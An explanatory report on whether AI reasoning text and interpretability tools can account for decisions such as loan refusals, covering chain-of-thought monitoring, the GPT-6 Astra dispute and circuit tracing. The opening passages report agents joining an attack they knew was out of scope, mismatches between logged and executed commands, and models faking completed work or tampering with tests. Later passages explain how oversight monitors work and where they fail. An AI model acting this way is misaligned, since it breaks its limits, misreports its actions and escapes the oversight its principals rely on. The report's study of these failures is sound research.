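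The text also gave evidence of what the agents had recognised before they acted. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and METR found none that concluded the attack was permitted. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

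These findings rest on what the agents wrote, and METR is more cautious about what they didn't. It found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to escape detection by people, but says stronger examples could exist. In Korbak's terms, a plan that takes days probably has to pass through the text. A motive doesn't have to, so an agent may also have had a reason that it never wrote down.

The count of 21 agents that wanted to help others illustrates the problem. In Young's experiments, models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency or authority. If the agents resembled those models, their reasoning may understate how many joined because others were doing so. The investigators could have tested this by rerunning an agent from the same point without the other agents' messages. But OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it, so METR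 couldn't query it.

The transcripts were also incomplete and in places false. METR estimates that they cover a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, the log showed a different command from the one the computer had run. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but can't exclude more subtle uses. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning. In the examples that METR prints, the reasoning reveals the substitution, so it helped to correct the log that an investigator would normally expect to check it against.

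Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and short passages were hard to interpret without their context, so METR marks doubtful parts of its paraphrases. The team delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were examining, and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says it can't rule out deliberately misleading analysis.

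### Questions that the text can settle

An investigator who has the lending agent's written reasoning can see what the agent wrote before it acted. If the text compares a debt of 0.5 with an income of 0.6, she knows which figure the agent worked with and can trace it to the credit agency. She may also find that the agent wrote that it was ignoring a rule. The longer and harder the calculation, the more reason she has to think the model used the intermediate results in the text.

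The text is much weaker evidence that something played no part. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that the manager's note did or didn't change the decision, and that the agent would never mention a note that had no effect. She reads the reasoning and finds no mention of it. If the model acknowledges 75 per cent of the factors that change its answers, as DeepSeek R1 did in Young's test, the probability that the note changed the decision falls from 50 to 20 per cent:

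0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2

If the model acknowledges only 25 per cent of such influences, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Chen's study, the probability that the note affected the decision falls only to about 43 per cent. Neither result would justify telling the applicant that the note made no difference.

To settle that question, the investigator needs a replay record to rerun the case without the note. She can also test whether the reasoning affected the decision. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. In the loan case, she could change the debt in the agent's reasoning from 0.5 to 0.4 and let the model continue. If it still refused the loan every time, the written comparison probably hadn't determined the decision.

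The strict form of the readability claim is therefore false, because written reasoning gives people a readable, partial record of a decision even though nobody designed it to be a record. It is most reliable when the model can't reach the decision without writing. A model may not need to write to refuse a routine loan, so an applicant could receive a clear and sensible page of reasoning that has little to do with why the bank's model turned her down.

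## Where a readable record conflicts with designers' aims

Developers may give up readable written reasoning if it conflicts with something they want more. They want models to be accurate, fast and cheap, and many also want to limit what competitors and courts can learn about them. Some of these conflicts are small for a bank that scores loan applications, but they are getting worse for the companies that build large language models.

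### Accuracy

Doshi-Velez and colleagues worried in 2017 that a legal demand for explanations could lead to worse decisions. Designers who had to explain everything might reject a good solution because nobody could reduce it to factors people understand. Even without such a law, the person in charge of a system might pass over its best answer for one easier to defend in court. Excluding the unexpected patterns that machine learning finds would defeat much of the purpose of using it.

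But explanations also prevent errors, since a borrower who knows why the bank refused her can point out a wrong figure. Suppose an opaque model makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 loan decisions, none of which anyone can find, and a readable model makes 700. The readable model ends up with fewer errors if its explanations help people correct more than 200 of its mistakes, or about 29 per cent. Where an opaque system still makes fewer errors overall, Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that society might accept it and only check that the errors don't fall on protected groups. They also mention a compromise in which regulators require explanations for a certain share of decisions and let the system use more complicated logic for the rest.

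The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that designers usually face this choice. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that when data come as a table of meaningful features, such as income, debt and late payments, interpretable models often predict about as well as black boxes. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and that may draw on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a rule with three conditions was about as accurate. It predicts that the police will arrest someone again within two years if the person is:

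- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

When a readable rule counts a young man's age and sex against him, he can at least see that it does, though being readable doesn't by itself make the rule fair.

Rudin argues that a given table of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. The loan network's six weights, for example, give the same decisions as a single line about four-fifths of income. Rudin does not claim to have proved that a simple model always exists, and finding one can take more computing and expert knowledge than training an opaque one. She also thinks readable models can end up more accurate, because people who understand a model notice faults in the data. The pneumonia model that rated patients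 with asthma as low-risk had such a fault.

A lender with ordinary tabular data therefore has little excuse for using an opaque scoring model unless it has seriously tried to find a readable one. The argument is weaker for a lending agent that reads letters and bank statements, because a single word means little without context and nobody has found a short rule for understanding a letter.

### Making the weights themselves readable

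OpenAI has tried to build readability directly into language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small transformers while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each unit therefore had only a few connections, which a person could trace, whereas a unit in an ordinary network may receive numbers from thousands of others. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed every part of the model that the task did not require and studied what remained.

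In one task, the model had to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit responded to any quotation mark, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head then copied the type of the opening mark to the place where the model had to produce the closing one. For this task, an investigator with an activation record could look up what each important number meant.

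Gao and colleagues' models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Rerunning a 10,000-token loan decision costs about 4 cents at GPT-5.2 prices, so the same multiple would raise the cost to between $4 and $42. A bank might pay that for a mortgage but not for every credit card application. It also couldn't buy such a model, because the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a capable language model has far more.

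### Longer reasoning from smaller models

It is cheaper to have an ordinary model write more. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured how much an observer can learn from models' written reasoning and what affects this. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, used GPT-5 Thinking as the observer, or monitor. It read another model's output and had to predict some property of that model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated. Their measure is

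g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating models that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest models that it does not flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two rates, so flagging models by coin toss gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 90 out of 100 models cheat, a monitor that flags all 100 is right 90 per cent of the time but scores 1 × 0 = 0. The difference between accuracy and this score matters when researchers compare models, because some cheat much more often than others.

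To use the measure, the researchers needed cases in which they knew the right answer. They obtained them with three kinds of test:

- *Intervention tests* change the input and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the output. In one, the researchers added a patient's own guess to a set of medical notes before asking for a diagnosis.
- *Process tests* use questions with few known routes to the answer. For a physics problem about the speed of a particle, experts listed three valid routes, and the monitor looked for evidence of at least one.
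- *Outcome tests* use tasks whose result reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have tampered with something.

The intervention tests can separate the effect of a hint from chance, which Young's experiment could not do because it ran each question only once. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model without a hint guesses among four answers, so it picks each one 25 per cent of the time. With a hint, it picks the hinted answer 85 per cent of the time. The hint must therefore account for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71 per cent, and a monitor that flags this share of them gets a perfect score for its true positive rate.

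This standard is lenient. In the example, the model follows the hint 80 times in 100 and guesses the other 20 times. A monitor could miss 20 of the 80 influenced answers and still get a perfect score, so a high score does not mean that the written reasoning revealed every influence.

Monitors that read only the written reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The older and smaller o3-mini offered one of the best balances between length and monitorability, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest of the models tested. Monitoring was weak on a set of tasks that the models could not complete because tools or information were missing. A model could deceive the user on these tasks just by claiming that it had done the work, which takes no reasoning.

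Guan and colleagues found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, lose little or no ability, and get text that is much easier to monitor. They call the extra cost of doing this a "monitorability tax".

A smaller model that writes a longer record could need more computation than a larger model that writes a shorter one. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights performs 70 trillion operations to write 500 tokens. If a model with 20 billion weights needs 3,000 tokens to do equally well, it performs 120 trillion, about 1.7 times as many. The applicant also waits longer for her answer, and the employee who reviews her complaint has to read for nine minutes instead of one and a half.

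In a preliminary experiment, Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions and also gave the resulting reasoning to the monitor, which improved monitorability substantially in many of their tests. A bank could do this only for disputed decisions, and so avoid paying for long reasoning every time, if it had saved the original exchange. Follow-up answers may still be rationalisations, so they can't replace rerunning the decision without the suspected factor. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of their datasets and the code for the measure, so other developers can check whether trading model size for longer reasoning works with their own models.

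### Why better models need fewer written steps

In 2025 Guan and colleagues saw no particular reason for worry in the trends they had measured. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is much less optimistic. The researchers used two properties as stand-ins for monitorability. One is how well a model performs without any written reasoning. The other is *controllability*, which is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains.

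Models perform better without written reasoning when they have lower *perplexity* after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Researchers often give its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −log P(actual next token)

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that the company has now reached scores below 0.8. A perfect predictor would give every actual token a probability of 1 and score zero. A model that has learned more from its training text can do in one pass what a weaker model has to do in several written steps, so a lending agent that once wrote down a subtotal for each month of a bank statement might in future write only the total.

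OpenAI also found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. It found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's ability to control its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to do this and that additional training after pretraining made them worse at it. The later finding suggests that developers can't rely on this pattern to continue.

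The researchers call both properties imperfect stand-ins but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may still write them, as many of the models Dhoot and colleagues tested did. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and its researchers want developers to check models' actions, results and internal computation as well as their written reasoning.

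This conflict is harder to avoid than the monitorability tax. A developer can accept longer reasoning, but no developer will want to give up better prediction, which is the main source of a model's general ability. The remaining option is to train models to keep writing informative text even when they no longer need it.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors (2026) propose an extra training stage to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. It rewards *mutual information* between the reasoning and the output, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If approval and refusal are equally likely, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning makes her 90 per cent sure of a refusal, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has removed 0.53 bits. They tried the method on three models whose reasoning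 had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three.

The method rewards text that helps a reader predict the answer, but such text can still be unfaithful to how the decision was made. "Debt too high, refuse" lets a reader predict a refusal perfectly, even if the manager's note changed the decision. The method may therefore be more useful to a supervisor who wants to stop a harmful action than to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

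### How recurrent depth works

One architectural change that could reduce the need for written steps is *recurrent depth*, also known as a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once. A looped one sends it through some of them several times. If the 80-layer model used a loop of 20 layers, the calculation for one token might run as follows:

1. The token passes through layers 1 to 30 as usual.
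2. Layers 31 to 50 process the resulting vector of 8,192 numbers and produce a new one.
3. The software sends this vector back to layer 31 instead of on to layer 51, and the same layers process it again with the same weights. It then does this once more, which makes three rounds in total.
4. The result passes through layers 51 to 80, and the program picks a token from the probabilities that the last layer produces.

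The model has weights for only 80 layers, but it runs the middle 20 three times, so each token goes through 30 + 3 × 20 + 30 = 120 layers of computation. Layer 31 can then use a total that layer 45 computed in the previous round, whereas an ordinary transformer would have to write that total down first. The model could add up an applicant's debts in one round and compare them with her income in the next.

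Three rounds take more computing than one, so any saving must come from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that looped transformers in some studies matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

The loop makes the part of the record that an investigator can't read larger, and may make the readable part smaller. A full activation record of this model would contain 120 vectors per token instead of 80, or about 2 megabytes instead of 1.3. But ordinary transformers also compute without producing text between their layers, and recurrent depth extends this. A looped model can still write out its reasoning between passes, and would stop doing so only if all the reasoning happened inside the loops.

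The amount of looping therefore matters. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much consecutive computation a model can do without going through natural language. For a model's tokens to count as natural language, its training must, among other conditions, start from natural language and add no new symbols to the ones it can output. Otherwise, a developer could replace words with a private code.

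Kahn also describes Prefix Sliding, a technique that keeps a model's instructions and its last few thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of the tokens in between. An operator could save a copy of this text because the model writes it before the software drops it. But steps that a model carries out inside a loop never become text, so an operator can save only the numbers.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

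On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a model's internal numbers instead of in words.

In the system card it published with Astra, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, an observer who sees everything the model produces can tell significantly less about Astra than about its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

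OpenAI has been less direct about the architecture. Hashim notes that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, did not deny using recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. *The Information*'s report therefore seems to be right that Astra uses loops. Critics infer that the loops made the model harder to monitor, but according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on LessWrong, OpenAI says that neither recurrent depth nor direct training pressure on the written reasoning caused the decline.

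Pachocki's main evidence is that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth means how much consecutive computation a model can do before it has to write something down. Even a factor of two could remove some written steps. If a calculation takes 400 consecutive layers, a model with 80 layers needs at least five passes and has to write four intermediate results, while a model with an effective depth of 160 needs at least three passes and writes two. Pachocki gave only the ratio, so outsiders can't check it without knowing the depth of both models.

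In Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release began, he accepts that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is shrinking and gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, and it becomes harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
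- Better pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning.

None of these depends on loops. Pachocki believes developers may be able to reverse part of the decline, and he wants to combine written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal numbers.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, takes a similar view from outside the company. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, which translated his article, he argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out fewer intermediate steps. He adds that Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach a similar level, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. He sees no evidence that the loops are the cause.

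This is a good explanation of why Astra writes less, but it doesn't fully explain the system card's finding that Astra is less monitorable than Sol at most lengths, even when the two write the same amount. Astra may do more of its work between one token and the next, because of either better pretraining or the loops. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, so the critics' explanation is plausible. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to train an equally capable version of Astra without loops and compare the two.

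Many critics reacted to the report before the model came out. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company appeared to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

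Several of them worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. He wants an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Pachocki shares some of this concern and has warned against "a race into unmonitorability", though he blames the reporting for that risk.

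Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper in which Korbak and colleagues urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The paper also asked developers to measure and report monitorability, and the EU's code of practice has them file these reports with the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI did report the decline, but a bank that moves from Sol to Astra still gets a less informative record, whatever caused the decline.

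### Hidden reasoning and trade secrets

OpenAI has hidden raw reasoning from its customers since it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from supervision. If customers could read it, the company would be under pressure to make it polite and inoffensive. Training a model on how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative, and OpenAI expects this to happen if the training pressure is strong enough.

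American law protects juries for a similar reason. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that courts can't compel jurors to give their reasons, partly because public accountability might push them towards popular but legally wrong verdicts. They saw no need to protect AI systems in the same way, since machines feel no social pressure. Pachocki's account suggests that training can affect AI systems much as social pressure affects jurors.

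His secondary reason was to prevent *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Reasoning text is especially useful for this because it contains the steps as well as the answer. The US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale.

This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to study the models. Guan and colleagues left Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series out of their comparison because the companies provided only summaries of the models' reasoning. An applicant's expert would have the same problem, and a summary could omit something important even if the reasoning included it.

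Doshi-Velez and colleagues reply that an explanation doesn't have to reveal a system's internals. They recommend having a separate system produce the explanation, in the form of a simple rule for a particular case. They call the rule faithful if it predicts the same result as the model when the input changes slightly. A regulator can test this by submitting slightly different inputs, without seeing the model's weights.

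Suppose the bank tells the first applicant, who has an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5, that it approves only debts below 0.48. The regulator tries debts of 0.45 and 0.55 and finds that the rule and the loan network agree. The regulator then raises the income to 0.65 with the debt still at 0.5. The rule still predicts a refusal, but the network gives a score of 4 × 0.65 − 5 × 0.5 = 0.1 and approves the loan. The bank's explanation was correct for changes in debt but left out the effect of income.

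Repeated testing can also reveal a simple secret rule. With income fixed at 0.6, each test application can halve the range in which the debt limit might lie, so seven are enough to find it to within 0.01. A competitor who repeated this for a few incomes would discover the four-fifths rule. The reply therefore works better for complicated models, which nobody can reconstruct from a handful of tests. For simple models, the bank may have to let only a regulator or a confidential auditor run the tests.

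Confidential access can work for written reasoning too, as it did in METR's investigation at OpenAI. Companies also sometimes decide that disclosure is worth the commercial risk. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, it acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly how it was progressing, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

### Lawsuits and the duty to delete

A lender may also prefer not to keep records because the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents. If a lending agent wrote that it was counting an applicant's postcode against her, the lender could lose the case because of that record.

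Suppose 100 applicants sue a bank that treated ten of them unlawfully. With complete records, the bank loses those ten cases and can defend itself in the other 90. Without records, perhaps only two of the ten can prove what happened, so the bank benefits from keeping none. This changes if courts draw conclusions against the bank from the missing records, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention as an established response. If courts do so in 20 of the 100 cases, the bank loses at least 20 and would have been better off with complete records.

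Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an American federal court may presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party had a duty to preserve the data and destroyed it to keep it from the other side. A bank that never programmed its software to save the reasoning behind its decisions hasn't destroyed anything, so the court couldn't presume this. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives designers less reason to build a record than a direct duty to log does, such as the one in the EU's AI Act.

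Privacy law can discourage designers from keeping readable records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires, and people can often demand that their data be erased. A system's written reasoning can be more sensitive than the application it assesses. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that AI systems can easily infer age, gender and social position from shopping data. An agent that reads bank statements might write that an applicant seems to be ill or pregnant, and the bank would then be storing something she never told it.

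The regulation exempts data needed to bring or defend a legal claim from the right of erasure. A bank could therefore encrypt its decision records, restrict who can open them, and delete them when the time limit for complaints has passed. If its software gives exactly repeatable results, the bank could store only the application, model version, settings and seed, and regenerate the reasoning when an applicant complains. The archive would then contain no written guesses about the health of people who never complained, though it would still contain their bank statements.

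## What interpretability can recover about a decision

If a bank can rerun a decision, it doesn't have to rely on what the model wrote about it. Investigators can change the inputs and see what happens to the output, or read the activations and try to work out what they mean. Anything they find in the activations is only a hypothesis until they test it by *intervention*, which means changing some activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

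### Explanations from inputs and outputs

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe two properties that the explanation of a decision should have. It should be *local*, meaning that it covers one decision and not the system's behaviour overall. One applicant's main problem may be her payment history, and another's may be her income. It should also stay faithful to the model when the facts change slightly, which they call *counterfactual faithfulness*. If f(x) is the model's decision on input x, and e(x) is the decision that the explanation's simple rule predicts, the rule is faithful when

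e(x′) = f(x′)

for the applicant's own input and for every small variation x′ of it. The rule doesn't have to hold for very different cases. An explanation of how a doctor treated a frail elderly patient need not apply to a young patient with cancer.

The refused applicant had an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5, and the loan network gave her a score of −0.1. If an investigator cuts the debt to 0.4, unit A rises to 0.8 and unit B falls to 0.2. The score becomes 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the network approves the loan. If the investigator instead raises the income to 0.7, the score becomes 0.3, which is also enough for approval. The investigator could give the applicant a local explanation that her debt was too high for her income, and that a debt below 0.48 or an income above 0.625 would have got her the loan.

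A rule based only on the debt limit of 0.48 can fail when income changes, and an investigator can measure how often. Across the nine combinations of incomes of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 with debts of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, this rule agrees with the network in seven. The rule that debt must be below four-fifths of income agrees in all nine.

These tests work best when an investigator can change one factor at a time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention a security system that works from images of faces. To test it for gender discrimination, an investigator would need a second face that was similar in every way except gender. A similar problem arises when an investigator suspects that a lending agent penalised an applicant for being pregnant. The investigator can delete purchases of baby clothes from her bank statement, but this also lowers the total spending it shows.

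### Same answers, different hidden units

Rescaling a hidden unit changes its activations but not the loan network's answers. Two networks can also give the same answers while different units are active. An engineer could build a second network that replaces unit B, which responds to overstretch, with a unit that does the opposite, and that also feeds both inputs directly into the score:

- A = max(0, 2 × income − debt), as before
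- C = max(0, income − 2 × debt)
- score = A − 2 × C + 2 × income − 4 × debt

For the refused applicant, A is 0.7 and C is 0, so the score is 0.7 − 0 + 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.1. For the approved applicant with a debt of 0.2, A is 1.0 and C is 0.2, so the score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.0. The original network gave the same scores, and the two networks agree on every other applicant too, because max(0, x) always equals x + max(0, −x). But of these two applicants, B is active only for the refused one and C only for the approved one.

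No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish these networks. The applicant has little reason to care, since either network would have refused her. The inner workings matter more when a model has too many possible inputs to test. Investigators can map the loan network's rule completely, but they cannot try every variation of a letter of several hundred words, only the ones they think of. By reading the activations, they might find a factor nobody had thought to test.

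### Probes

The simplest tool for reading activations is a *probe*, which detects one concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. To build it, the researcher collects activations from texts that involve the concept and from a wider set of texts, then computes a direction that separates them. One method is to subtract averages:

p = average activation with the concept − average activation overall

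For a new text with activation h, the probe returns p · h, a number that is high if the concept is probably present. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built such probes for steps that Anthropic's Claude models work out but don't mention. For each step, such as the country China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it.

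A probe may detect a concept that plays no part in the decision. Suppose the loan network had a third hidden unit that copied the applicant's age but had an output weight of zero. A probe could read her age perfectly from this unit, but changing the unit's value from 30 to 60 would leave the score the same. This intervention shows that the network contains her age but doesn't use it, which a court would want to know in an age discrimination case.

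Probes are easy to use, but researchers have to guess the right concept first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expect that finding a hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, particularly as models become more capable. They prefer to break activations down without a predefined list of concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* learns its own list of concepts from a language model's internal activity. Researchers need such a tool because a single unit in the model usually responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have units, so they spread each concept over several.

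Suppose a model has only two numbers to represent three topics in a bank statement. It represents late payments with the activation (1, 0), gambling with (−0.5, 0.87) and medical bills with (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is −0.5 for both gambling and medical bills, so it has no clear meaning on its own. But if most statements involve only one of the topics, a researcher can identify the topic with three *features*, one for each. Each feature takes the dot product of the activation and its topic's direction, and replaces a negative result with zero. For the activation (1, 0), the late-payment feature gives 1 and the other two give 0, because their dot products are −0.5.

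In a real model nobody knows the directions, so the autoencoder has to learn them. It takes in an activation vector h, computes a much longer list of feature values f, and then rebuilds the vector from them as ĥ:

f = max(0, W₁h + b)

ĥ = W₂f

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b to make this sum as small as possible:

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each activation with only a few. λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, then test the label by suppressing or strengthening the feature and checking how the model's output changes.

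*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known weaknesses of this approach. Some features are too narrow. A narrow feature can also take over cases from a general one, so a feature for American cities may exclude New York and Los Angeles. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders perform poorly at classifying texts and steering a model's output.

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called a *transcoder*. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) explains that a transcoder learns to imitate what part of a layer does to its input, so it can substitute for that part. This variant also produces narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. An investigator who searched a lending agent's activations for one "late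 payment" feature could similarly miss late payments that a different feature represents.

### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show how one led to another. Circuit tracing adds the connections and returns an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how much each part contributed to the next. The loan network is small enough to do this by hand. Each connection contributes the value at its start multiplied by its weight, so for the refused applicant the contributions are:

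- into A: 1.2 from income and −0.5 from debt, which makes 0.7
- into B: −0.6 from income and 1.0 from debt, which makes 0.4
- into the score: 0.7 from A and −0.8 from B, which makes −0.1

Summed over both routes, income adds 2.4 to the score and debt takes away 2.5. An investigator can then set B to zero. The score rises to 0.7 and the network approves the loan, so the overstretch unit was decisive. In the second network, C is already zero for this applicant, so setting it to zero would change nothing.

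For a language model, the method of Ameisen and colleagues has five steps:

1. They train a transcoder to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, of which 235 were active for an average token.
2. They run a prompt through the model. Wherever the features fail to reproduce its numbers, they add the difference as an "error node". They copy the attention numbers, which determine how information moves between tokens, from the original run.
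3. They choose one token of the answer and calculate how much each feature contributed to it, directly or through other features.
4. They discard the weakest connections, label the remaining features, and group similar ones by hand.
5. They test the result by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

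A medical example is closer to the decisions that people dispute. The researchers described a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. In the graph, pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits the bile disorders it had also represented.

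### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes. The first route goes from features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to a feature for a sum near 92. The second goes from features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when they traced the answer it had given before this explanation, they found the same two routes. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment made a similar mistake when they gave a common reason,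 rather than the real one, for naming Tide.

Testing inputs and outputs would not have exposed the false explanation, because the method the model described and the one traced inside it both give 95. An intervention supports the traced account. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model filled in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

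If a lending agent added up an applicant's debts wrongly, an engineer who believed its explanation might look for a carrying error, even though the agent doesn't add by carrying. But engineers can misread features too. Ameisen and colleagues checked their addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they had mislabelled several by relying on text examples alone. For example, they had labelled the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. A label such as "unreliable borrower" would be much harder to check.

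### How often tracing works and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and say even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In a less successful medical case, the model suggested asking a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain. The graph linked this to two heart conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one against the other.

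Some of the failures have measurable causes. When Ameisen and colleagues fully replaced the original parts of a small 18-layer model with features, it chose the same next token as before in only half of the test cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error in reproducing the original numbers was 21.7 per cent. Error nodes fill these gaps, but nobody can interpret them. In a disguised request for malicious software, error nodes made up almost all the nodes on the disguised words.

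Because the method copies the attention numbers, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In one test, the model had to choose among three dates for the end of the Second World War and correctly answered "B" (1945). The graph linked this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)" but did not show how the model had recognised the right date. A graph of a lending agent's choice of "refuse" from a list of options might be equally uninformative.

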